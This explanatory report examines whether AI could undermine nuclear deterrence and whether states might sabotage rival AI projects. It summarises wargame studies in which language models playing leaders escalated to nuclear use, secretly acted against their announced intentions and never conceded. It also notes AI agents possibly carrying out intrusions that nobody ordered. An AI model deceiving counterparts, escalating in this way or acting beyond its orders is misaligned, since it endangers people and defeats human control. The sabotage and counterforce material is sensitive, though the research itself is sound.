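Russia and China carry some of their missiles on large trucks that move between hiding places. An attacker has to know where each truck is when the warhead arrives, so old information is of little use. A truck that a satellite saw an hour ago, driving at 50 kilometres an hour, could be anywhere in a circle of about 7,900 square kilometres. If each warhead wrecks any launcher within 3 kilometres, covering that circle would take about 280 warheads. If the delay were only 15 minutes, the attacker would need about 17.

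AI can shorten the delay between picking up signs of a missile launcher and striking it, because it can search satellite images and intercepted signals much faster than human analysts. Winter-Levy points out that China shows its launchers in parades, so other countries have plenty of pictures for training the software. But the delay also includes the warhead's flight time, which AI cannot reduce much.

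The countermeasures are often cheap. Lalwani mentions hanging nets over roads, using dummy launchers and moving at night or under cloud, and Winter-Levy adds faster trucks. In a crisis, a country could also attack the satellites, though its rival might take that as the start of a war.

Evidence from past wars on how well missile launchers can be destroyed is mixed. In 1991 the American-led coalition flew more than a thousand sorties against Iraq's mobile missile launchers, but nobody could later confirm that it had destroyed any. In 2025 Israel said it had destroyed about half of Iran's launchers in twelve days. That is a great improvement, but Israeli aircraft controlled the sky over much of Iran, and Iran was still firing missiles on the last day.

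Bombers parked in the open are easier targets. In June 2025 Ukraine used drones smuggled deep into Russia to hit several air bases, damaging bombers of types that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia still had its submarines and land-based missiles. Large nuclear powers keep more than one kind of weapon so that an attack on one kind leaves them with the others.

### Cutting off the order to retaliate

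A country's nuclear command network detects an attack, lets leaders confer, and carries their orders to the forces. The American network has more than 150 separate systems, according to Lalwani. AI might find flaws in such a network much as it found its way through the simulated company networks in AISI's tests. Winter-Levy considers this the most plausible way for AI to threaten a country's ability to retaliate, and the hardest for outsiders to assess, because states keep the details secret.

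A cyberattack would probably disable the defender's network only temporarily, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons before the defender could repair it. Even a long failure might not stop retaliation. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions for what to do if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that could pass on launch orders after an attack had killed the leadership, though accounts of how it worked differ.

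Fearon's main remedy is to physically isolate the networks from all others (air-gapping). Some orders must still travel by radio, and for these he suggests combining encryption with printed tables of random codes. No mathematical discovery can break a random code that is kept secret and used only once, so these codes would withstand weaknesses like those that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in December 2026. A spy could still steal the tables, and an enemy could jam the radio signals.

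### Shooting down what is left

A warhead from Russia or China would reach the United States within about 30 minutes, travelling at up to 20 times the speed of sound. AI could predict its path sooner and help tell warheads from decoys. But attackers can usually add decoys more cheaply than defenders can add interceptors, and they can stage misleading missile tests to spoil the data the AI learns from. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

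A defence that would fail against a full attack might still work against the few missiles that survive a first strike. If the strike destroys 95 per cent of 100 weapons and the defence stops 80 per cent of the rest, each weapon has a 1 per cent chance of getting through. The attacker then has the same 37 per cent chance of complete success as in the table, with much less accurate bombing. A government may therefore see its rival's missile shield as preparation for an attack.

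Even a perfect shield would stop only missiles. Fearon thinks a threatened state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could carry a nuclear warhead to a coastal city.

### Could an attacker know that it would work?

Fearon's strongest objection is that even a very capable AI could not reliably estimate an attack's chance of success. An attack on a large arsenal involves thousands of steps, any of which might fail, and nobody can rehearse it against the real target. A simulation is only as good as its assumptions about the enemy. Lalwani asks how a president would react if an AI system reported with certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

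The defender can also make itself unpredictable. If a commander tosses a coin to decide which road a launcher takes, no amount of intelligence will let the attacker predict the route before the toss. The attacker would have to watch the launcher after it set off, and decoys would make that harder.

Fearon also relies on the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that some of the necessary calculations are beyond any computer. To follow many vehicles with several sensors, an attacker must work out which signals come from the same vehicle. If two sensors each detect 10 vehicles, there are about 3.6 million ways to match the signals. A third sensor raises the number to about 13 trillion. With 20 vehicles, half of which could be decoys, there are more than two billion billion ways to match the signals from just two sensors.

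These numbers overstate the difficulty in ordinary cases. Computers can quickly find the best match between two sensors without trying every possibility. For three or more, no known method is always fast, but approximate methods often work well. A signal with a distinctive feature also rules out most of the wrong matches. An attacker only needs a good enough match, which may be much easier to find than the best one.

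Geist's argument is stronger when it relies on missing information. No computer can recover a detail the sensors never recorded, and if a decoy gives off the same signals as a launcher, better analysis will not tell them apart. A defender is therefore better off investing in good decoys than hoping the enemy's computers will be too slow.

### Could AI outrun the countermeasures?

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that nuclear arsenals are becoming easier to destroy. They warned in 2006 that the age of mutual destruction was ending, and they still held that view in 2023, according to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*. Much of their case rests on missile accuracy. They calculated in 2017 that an American land-based missile had about a 74 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo, up from 54 per cent in 1985, and that the chance for a submarine-launched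 missile had risen from 9 to 80 per cent. They also argued that better sensors were making nuclear forces harder to hide.

Their argument applies best to small arsenals. North Korea has far fewer weapons for an attacker to find than Russia does, and the attacker's missile defences may work well against the few that survive. For large arsenals, the silo figures are still far below the 99.9 per cent that an attacker would need. The attacker can improve its odds by aiming several warheads at each silo, but extra warheads do not help against submarines it has not found.

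Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a country with a large lead in AI could put even a superpower's arsenal at risk. In a related essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, he argues that AI-assisted research could make it practical to design and field the weapons needed for such a strike. The countermeasures Fearon describes take time to build, so if AI let one country do twenty years of research in one year, its rival might not recognise the danger soon enough.

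Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very rapid progress could change their conclusion, but they think deterrence will probably survive. A country with a new design for an underwater sensor must still build the sensors and place them at sea, perhaps in the millions, before it can use them to find submarines. A rival would have a good chance of noticing, and could respond with nets, decoys and more frequent movement, which need no advanced AI. Pimpale's case is stronger if robots can build the equipment as fast as AI can design it, or if the decisive weapon is software, which needs no factory and may leave nothing for a rival to see.

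### Does better warning calm leaders or frighten them?

AI could also change how a government judges whether an attack is under way. In September 1983, Soviet warning computers indicated incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided the system was wrong and reported a malfunction. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) fears that a future officer might trust an AI system too much to do the same. Psychologists call this automation bias. Developers would also have to train the system mainly on simulated attacks, since there are no recordings of real ones.

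The chance that an alarm is genuine depends on how likely an attack already was. Suppose a warning system never misses an attack and gives one false alarm every ten years. In a calm year with a 1 in 1,000 chance of attack, an alarm would be genuine only about 1 per cent of the time. In a tense month with a 5 per cent chance of attack, it would be genuine about 86 per cent of the time. That is above many of the thresholds at which striking first seems better than waiting.

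If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, an alarm in the tense month would be genuine about 98 per cent of the time, so leaders would be more likely to act on a false one when it came. The better system would still be safer overall, provided it was as good as leaders believed. If the system was no better than the old one, or an enemy had learned to fool it, their extra confidence would be dangerous.

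Horowitz expects that people will tend to trust a new technology more than it deserves at first, and less than it deserves after some disappointments. He also doubts that armed forces would hand early warning over to AI entirely, because they want systems that work and leaders want to keep control of escalation.

Training may help people judge how far to trust AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with members of the public and found the military group better at this. An elderly president woken at night might not do as well. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that leaders under stress are prone to automation bias, and that AI may give commanders lists of options that leave out imaginative ways to avoid war.

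AI could also reduce fear of an attack. An analyst with good software might confirm within minutes that a rival's launchers had not moved, giving leaders more time to think. The effect depends largely on whether governments use the time saved to check or to launch sooner.

### What happens when language models play the leaders?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will control the use of nuclear weapons, but AI could still shape the advice those humans receive. Researchers have therefore tested how language models act when put in charge of imaginary countries.

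In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games between pairs of models, using GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model led one of two nuclear-armed countries in a crisis, such as a dispute over an ally or a fear of being struck first. Every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Over 329 turns, the models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning.

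Each model led a country 14 times. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind intended for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened an all-out nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession. Nuclear threats and attacks seldom deterred the opponent, which reduced its level of force only 25 per cent of the time afterwards.

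GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. This resembles the logic of preemption, in which waiting looks worse as time runs out. But the games with deadlines also had different stories, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

Payne also built accidents into the games. A nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming more severe than the one the model had chosen, and the opponent could not tell that this was a mistake. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from such accidents, after it had chosen an extreme but less severe action. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once, by the fourth turn of a game about the fear of a first strike. In another game with that theme, Claude wrote that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for an attack, and it chose to de-escalate.

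The rules of the game probably encouraged escalation, because the side that took the more severe action gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won. A real leader might not consider it a victory to gain a province after a nuclear exchange. Payne tested no human players, so we can't conclude from the 95 per cent figure that models are more warlike than people would be under the same rules.

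In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked models single questions and got very different results. They gave eight models 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, with real countries in the leading role, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent.

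Part of the gap comes from counting games instead of decisions. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions each. If a model had an independent 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons at each decision, it would use them in 47 per cent of 31-decision games. The rest of the gap probably reflects the rules, the stories and the way each move provoked the next. GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so differences between models cannot explain the whole gap.

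Jensen and colleagues also found that the models were inconsistent. They put every question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, a model sometimes recommended a nuclear threat or attack and at other times something milder. A leader who asked only once would not know whether the model would give a different answer if asked again. The models also chose a nuclear threat or attack 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea, compared with 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in strategy.

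Small changes in the instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models played a country whose rival had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. Jensen and colleagues report that some of the models recommended a nuclear attack far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

Earlier experiments also suggested that language models tend to escalate and are sensitive to wording. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had five models run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days, and all five were prone to sudden escalation. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the experiment with one small model. Asking it to think about de-escalation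 before acting cut its average escalation score by 57 per cent and eliminated its few nuclear actions. A hurried official could presumably make a model more escalatory just as easily.

The best comparison of AI models with people used older models. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts in 48 teams, and separately to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The game had 21 possible actions, none of them nuclear. The number of actions that a model chose about as often as the experts did was 16 for GPT-3.5, ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. The models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired on, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use a new AI weapon for targeting. Telling the models that the players they were simulating were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths"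 made no significant difference, which suggests that they were poor at imitating particular leaders.

Together, these experiments give good reason not to rely on a single answer from a language model in a crisis. They are much weaker evidence on whether AI advice would make war more likely, because no one has tested how real leaders would respond to it, and the models used are several generations old.

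### A planned strike or a frightened one?

A government that plans a strike in calm times has to weigh it against remaining at peace. Even if AI raised its chance of destroying each of a rival's 100 weapons from 50 to 90 per cent, about ten would survive, and the government would lose several cities in a war it did not need to fight.

History suggests that leaders see it this way. In September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, an adviser to President Kennedy outlined a surprise attack on the Soviet Union, which then had only a handful of missiles that could reach the United States. The plan seemed to have a fair chance of success, but nobody could rule out millions of American deaths, and Kennedy never ordered it.

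Partial success is much more valuable to a government that expects an attack, because it lowers the chance of attack at which striking first makes sense. Suppose each of the rival's 100 weapons would destroy one city. If a first strike would destroy half of them, the government would lose 50 cities by striking and 100 by waiting and being attacked, so striking first reduces its expected losses only if the chance of attack is above 50 per cent. If AI lets the strike destroy 90 per cent, the government would lose only ten cities by striking, and the threshold falls to 10 per cent, even though the same improvement would be useless for a planned strike.

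Leaders may not count losses this way. If they saw losing ten cities as 80 per cent as bad as losing 100, the threshold would stay at 80 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the government knows how effective its strike would be. Fearon thinks that AI-assisted hacking could make both sides less sure of this, because neither would know whether the other had got into its systems, and that this doubt would favour caution.

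AI probably adds more to the risk of a strike made in fear than to the risk of a planned one. Fearon thinks so too, though he presents this as a guess. A state planning a strike needs to be nearly certain about thousands of steps, but a frightened state only has to believe that waiting would be worse. A rumour about a rival's AI could help create that belief.

States can add to the danger when they try to protect their weapons. Fakti's *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025), which reports on Winter-Levy and Lalwani's work, warns that a state that fears an AI attack on its command network may cut the number of steps needed to launch. That would make its forces harder to disarm but leave fewer chances to catch a mistake. In December 2025 the Pentagon said that China was making progress towards being able to launch its missiles before an enemy's landed, according to the Arms Control Association.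 China has said only that it is improving its early warning, response speed and forces' ability to survive.

Automation can serve the same purpose. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) argues that AI could make nuclear threats more effective, and Payne notes that this may be because automated threats leave humans less room to back down. States least sure that their weapons would survive a first strike have the most to gain from such a system, and Horowitz expects them to take the greatest risks with AI. The most dangerous warning systems may therefore end up in the countries where a false alarm is hardest to ignore.

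## Would a state attack a rival's AI project, and can that threat keep the peace?

A state is unlikely to attack a nuclear-armed rival's AI project, because the risk of war is obvious and the benefit may last only months. Spying and quiet sabotage are much more likely than bombing. The threat of sabotage might discourage a race for dominance as long as the strongest AI needs large, visible data centres, but it would be a much weaker deterrent if a project could run on a few thousand chips. No government is publicly known to have attacked a foreign AI project to keep it from reaching AGI.

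### When would AI tempt a state to attack?

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined what might push a government into a preventive attack over AGI. The pressure is greatest when the government expects AGI to shift power far and fast, believes an attack would stop the shift at a bearable cost, and thinks it will end up fighting the rival anyway. The two RAND researchers considered three scenarios:

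- A state attacks to prevent a monopoly, because a rival seems about to get AGI first.
- A state that already has AGI attacks to preserve its monopoly before a rival can catch up.
- Several states are acquiring AGI at once, and one attacks because another is pulling ahead.

They concluded that war was unlikely, but more likely to start as an attempt to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one. Their revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions but compares preventive attacks instead of preventive wars. The new wording fits better because a government might bomb a single building and hope to avoid a war.

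A state without AGI has more to fear than one that has it, but it is also less sure how real the danger is and whether an attack would help. Suppose it gives even odds to each of three independent claims: that the rival is close to AGI, that AGI would let the rival dominate it, and that an attack would prevent this. It would then see only a one-in-eight chance that attacking would avert a real danger. A state that already has AGI has seen what the technology can do. It may also have used AGI to improve its weapons and defences, which would make an attack look more reliable and less harmful to itself.

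The closest precedent for such a monopoly is the American one on atomic bombs, which lasted from 1945 to 1949. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve it, although some prominent people urged it to threaten war. It had few bombs for much of that time, knew little about where the Soviet programme was, and feared that Soviet troops would overrun Western Europe. American intelligence also expected the monopoly to last several years longer than it did. A state with AGI might face fewer of these obstacles, but it could also misjudge how long its monopoly would last.

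### Who believes in a decisive advantage?

Mueller argued in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for peace than the technology does. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) traces much of the danger to the belief that the first country to get AGI would keep a lasting advantage. A leader who instead expects AGI to spread as electricity did can accept coming second.

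Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, takes the opposite view in Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay series. He expects superintelligence to make older armed forces "hopelessly outclassed" within years. He thinks the advantage would be decisive even against nuclear weapons, because better sensors could find submarines and vast numbers of mouse-sized drones could sabotage an enemy's missiles. Winter-Levy and Lalwani's objection applies here too, since the attacker would have to build the drones and put them in place before the enemy noticed.

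Similar ideas reached the US government. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, three beliefs became popular in American policy circles after the release of ChatGPT: that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever reached it first would gain lasting dominance. The Biden administration responded mainly by restricting China's access to advanced chips. In November 2024, the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, went further. Its *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

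So far, this belief has led to trade restrictions and calls for spending, not air strikes. Some experts also question it. In Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, the political scientist Alex Weisiger doubts that a highly intelligent machine would find as many chances for decisive victory as people imagine. Jacob Stokes, a former White House official now at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues in its *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that a country would still have to turn AGI into wealth and power, and might sometimes be unable to.

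Stokes also finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for the Chinese government but does not guide China's AI developers as it does Silicon Valley's. If Chinese leaders doubt that AGI is close, they have less reason to attack an American project. But they might also be caught off guard, change their minds suddenly, and have little time to look for alternatives to force.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark discusses a resulting dilemma in his newsletter, Import AI. Leaders who know nothing about powerful AI cannot prepare for it, but Burdette and Demelash's findings suggest that convincing them of its power could make an attack more likely.

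### How mutual sabotage might deter a race

In March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed using the fear of attack to discourage an AI race. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other. If a state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and a state that expected this would have less reason to try.

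The argument starts with a country watching a rival approach superintelligence. If the rival keeps control of the system, it may be able to dominate everyone else. If the rival loses control, the system may threaten everyone, including the rival's allies. Because of the commitment problem, the country cannot rely on the rival's promise to behave well, so it has a strong motive to stop the project.

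A state also has the means to sabotage a rival's AI project. The most advanced AI depends on data centres too large and hot to hide easily, laboratories with weak security, and a fragile chip supply chain. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the United States and China can already sabotage each other's projects, whether or not either adopts MAIM as policy.

They describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

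1. **Espionage.** Spies find out how far the rival has got.
2. **Covert sabotage.** Insiders or hackers quietly spoil a training run, perhaps by tampering with the data.
3. **Open cyberattack.** Hackers disable data centres or the power stations that supply them.
4. **Physical attack.** Missiles, bombs or saboteurs destroy the data centres.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds steps that a desperate government might consider, including frequent assassinations of leading researchers and nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure. The most extreme is a nuclear explosion high above the United States, which would damage electronics across much of the country. He thinks each escalation is much less likely than the one before it.

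To make the arrangement safer, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to tell each other which activities would provoke sabotage and how it might escalate. Developers would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Inspections, perhaps partly by AI, would show each side what the other was doing. Hendrycks and colleagues also oppose a Manhattan Project for AGI because rivals would see it as a bid for dominance and might attack it.

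As Wohlstetter and Schelling explained, a country whose nuclear force would survive an attack can wait instead of striking first. MAIM, however, requires AI projects to remain open to attack, so if one country starts moving its computers underground, its rival has a reason to strike before the work is finished. MAIM's supporters therefore want governments to avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation.

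Relying on MAIM conflicts with keeping AI away from small groups, which requires strong security. Delaney suggests that someone who favours MAIM should not want laboratories to adopt the highest level of cybersecurity, because rival states need to be able to see what the laboratories are doing. A laboratory might aim for a middle level that keeps out criminals but not Chinese or American intelligence. That level becomes harder to find as AI brings criminals' hacking skills closer to those of states.

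### How likely is MAIM to hold?

Delaney broke the argument into three claims and estimated the probability of each, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He saw about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China did expect this, he saw a 60 per cent chance that it would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months. If it carried out such attacks, he saw a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war.

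Multiplying these figures gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM would work as its supporters describe.

| Outcome | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
| China expects to lose its power but does not delay the US much | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| China delays the US, which does not back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |
| China delays the US, which backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |

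The 17 per cent outcome is the most alarming, because two nuclear powers would be in open conflict over something both considered vital. It would not always lead to war, since the United States might repair the damage and carry on. But on Delaney's figures, there is a 40 per cent chance that the United States refuses to give way if China attacks effectively.

The probabilities are personal judgements, and Delaney points out that the claims affect one another. If China expected the United States to retaliate fiercely, it would be less likely to attack. Russia might be more willing than China to take the risk, because it has little hope of competing in AI.

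### Could a rival tell how close the danger was?

A government that threatens to stop a dangerous AI project must know when one exists. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warned in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too early. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold added that a sudden jump in AI's abilities could catch a government unprepared.

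Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that these dangers come from the race itself. States would misread each other even without MAIM, and inspections would at least give them better information. They also did not accept that governments might lack the foresight to act, since intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and prepare ways to disrupt it as part of their job.

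This reply explains where the danger comes from, but not whether MAIM reduces it. Inspections would help if both sides allowed them. Otherwise, each government would have a plan for sabotage and the same poor information as before.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that outsiders have poor information. Until Kaplan's disclosure, analysts had typically overestimated how much computing power Anthropic used to train its models. Spies may do better, but even stolen plans would leave much unclear. OpenAI could not rule out from its own early tests that Astra had crossed the company's highest threshold for hacking ability. A foreign government would probably find it harder than OpenAI did to judge whether Astra had crossed it.

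### What would count as going too far?

Hendrycks and colleagues propose forbidding what they call intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and each generation designs the next. They distinguish this from research in which AI assists people, which is already routine.

The difficulty is that AI can take over research gradually. Suppose AI does its share of the research almost instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed. If AI does half the work, the research goes twice as fast. At 90 per cent it goes ten times as fast, and at 99 per cent a hundred times. A project could therefore pull far ahead without reaching full automation. Delaney notes that a country could also expand its computing and its training runs in steps too small to provoke an attack.

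David Abecassis, another critic, argued that even a clear line might come too late for rivals to respond, because recursion could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that in most projections it would take months to years. If it turned out to be faster, governments could agree on an earlier line and use inspections to check that everyone respected it.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence doesn't need exact lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, but they haven't specified how destructive it would have to be. No cyberattack has taken down the American power grid, and Hendrycks and Khoja cite this as evidence that vague threats can work. But rivals may have had other reasons for leaving the grid alone, such as having nothing to gain from an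 attack in peacetime.

Ambiguous threats also deter some actions better than others. People planning an attack on a power grid know that it is hostile and that they are taking a risk. AI researchers who automate a little more of their work each month may see themselves as running a business and not expect to provoke a foreign government, so a threat can deter them only if they understand that it applies to them.

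### Why stop, if sabotage costs no more than stopping?

Rehman and colleagues also questioned whether the threat would deter anyone. A state loses its AI programme whether it gives the programme up or a rival successfully sabotages it, so it might as well carry on and hope the sabotage fails.

Whether this objection succeeds depends on how much a state can keep by holding back. Suppose a successful bid for superintelligence is worth 100 and sabotage would leave the state with nothing. Holding back is also worth nothing if it means giving up AI altogether, so the state should race even if it has only a tiny chance of escaping sabotage. But if the state could hold back and keep ordinary AI worth 50, racing would be the better choice only if the chance of sabotage was below 50 per cent.

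Hendrycks and Khoja lean towards the second case. They would aim the threat at especially risky methods, such as recursion, so that a state could continue with safer ones. They add that MAIM could be useful even against a state determined to race. The state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow its research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

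Mild sabotage deters less than severe sabotage, however. If hackers only spoiled a training run and left the state with AI worth 40, the state would still do better by racing unless the chance of sabotage was above 83 per cent. A threat to bomb is more frightening but harder to believe, like a threat of nuclear retaliation for a minor attack.

### Would the sabotage stay limited?

Michael Mazarr, one of the RAND critics, describes MAIM in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* as a "hyperactive" version of mutual assured destruction with a "relentless danger of preemptive action". Under nuclear deterrence, states don't have to act as long as nobody attacks, whereas under MAIM a state may have to act repeatedly, each time at some risk of war. If each of five acts of sabotage had a 5 per cent chance of starting a war, the overall chance of war would be about 23 per cent.

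Delaney gives a further reason to expect escalation. The computers that train AI also support the economy and the armed forces, so the victim might see an attack on them as the start of a wider war. States have also long tolerated much hacking, but bombing a rival's civilian laboratories would break with how they normally treat each other.

Hendrycks and Khoja see gradual escalation as an advantage, because a state can use a small act of sabotage to warn a rival that it has gone too far and still leave time to negotiate. They also reject Rehman and colleagues' description of the threat as "unilateral and coercive", arguing that the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor and that sabotage can be self-defence. They expect international norms to change as governments understand the stakes, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

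Sabotage sends this message only if the victim interprets it correctly. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can work without attribution, because the risk of sabotage discourages a project no matter who is responsible. But a government cannot negotiate with a saboteur it cannot identify. It might also mistake an accident for a warning, for example if AI agents carry out an intrusion that nobody ordered.

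Supporters have also presented the threat in different ways. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they told a general audience that the United States must make clear that a destabilising AI project "will provoke retaliation". Hendrycks and Khoja later insisted that MAIM depends only on disrupting the project itself, not on retaliation. This difference could affect how a rival decides to respond.

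They themselves compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with when it was struck in June 2025, whereas China has hundreds. Those strikes also didn't settle the matter, and the United States and Israel were bombing Iran again less than nine months later.

### Would MAIM survive cheap AI?

MAIM assumes that a serious AI project is easy to find. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, describes training clusters of more than 100,000 chips. It expects a single training run to need up to a gigawatt of power, enough for a city, and nobody can hide such a site from satellites.

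But some strong models need much less. A training run of 10^26 operations, more than Anthropic used for most of its 2026 Claude models, would occupy about 29,000 chips for 100 days if each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At 1.5 kilowatts a chip, the run would draw about 43 megawatts. If better methods made training ten times as efficient, it would need only about 2,900 chips and 4 megawatts, which is as much power as many factories use. Developers also run experiments, so a whole project would need more computing than its final training run.

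Better methods would also shorten the delay an attack causes. A developer that loses 90 per cent of its chips can reach the same result once its methods are ten times as efficient. The next table shows how long that would take if the number of chips needed for a given result halved every year or every four months. It assumes that the developer cannot replace its chips and that losing them does not slow its search for better methods.

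| Share of chips destroyed | Delay if the need halves every 12 months | Delay if it halves every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 months | 4 months |
| 75% | 24 months | 8 months |
| 90% | 40 months | 13 months |
| 99% | 80 months | 27 months |

If methods improve quickly, an attacker would have to destroy nearly everything to delay a rival's project by even two years. Replacing the chips would shorten that delay, while losing experiments would lengthen it. The researchers' knowledge and any copies of the models stored elsewhere would also survive an attack.

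If strong AI were cheap, more countries and companies could build it, and a saboteur would have to stop all of them. A saboteur with an 80 per cent chance of stopping each of ten independent projects would have about an 11 per cent chance of stopping all ten. Some of those projects might belong to allies. Threats would be even less effective against a small group that had downloaded a model, because it would have no large data centre to lose.

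But cheap AI would also give states less reason for sabotage. If China could match each American advance within months, it would have little fear of permanent domination. Delaney considers this one of the main reasons China might never attack, although China's shortage of chips could keep it behind even if it had the same models.

Deterrence could fail if a small, hidden project improved itself very quickly, because its owner could gain a large lead before rivals knew where to strike. A government that feared this might attack every site it suspected, or attack a project before it became small enough to hide. MAIM therefore works best when AI is powerful enough to frighten governments but still needs buildings that they can find.

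### What the attacks on Amazon's data centres revealed

In early March 2026, within days of the first American and Israeli air strikes of a new war, Iran's Revolutionary Guards sent drones against Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The drones caused fires, damaged buildings and interrupted the power supply. The Intercept (2026) called this the first deliberate attack on private companies' data centres in military history.

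They hit three sites, according to Truthdig's *Bombs Over Big Tech*. Banking services and apps stopped working properly, and Amazon strongly recommended that customers move their work to data centres in other regions. According to Georgia Tech, an apparently American or Israeli missile struck a data centre belonging to Iran's state-run Bank Sepah in Tehran later that month, and Iranian state media claimed an attack on an Oracle data centre in Dubai in April.

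These attacks confirm that data centres are easy to damage. Their owners protect them against intruders but not against drones and missiles, as Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) points out. But the attacks do not show that a state would go to war to stop AGI, because Iran was retaliating for the bombing of its territory and the sites provided general computing services to customers across the Middle East.

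The damage is also a poor guide to how long an attack could delay an AI project. Amazon's customers could move to other data centres because ordinary computing is widely available, but a developer that lost a cluster of 100,000 specialised chips would struggle to find another. On the other hand, the Gulf states are close to Iran, and a country attacking data centres deep inside the United States or China would have to cover much greater distances and get past stronger defences. Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers suggests that smuggled drones might manage it.

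The war also suggests that an AI project is more likely to be attacked during a conflict that began over something else than in a war started over AI. A government that would never start a war to set back its rival's AI might take the opportunity once the two countries were already fighting. Delaney thinks that attacks on American AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if fighting had already broken out over Taiwan.

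### The Stokes controversy

Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI*, published by the American think tank CNAS on 27 August 2026, recommends that officials rehearse "when and how the United States might intervene" against a Chinese AGI project. It also advises the US government to prepare to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first, and to open diplomatic channels with China on AI. Its recommendations do not include an attack, although news outlets around the world ran headlines in September saying that the think tank wanted to bomb Chinese data centres.

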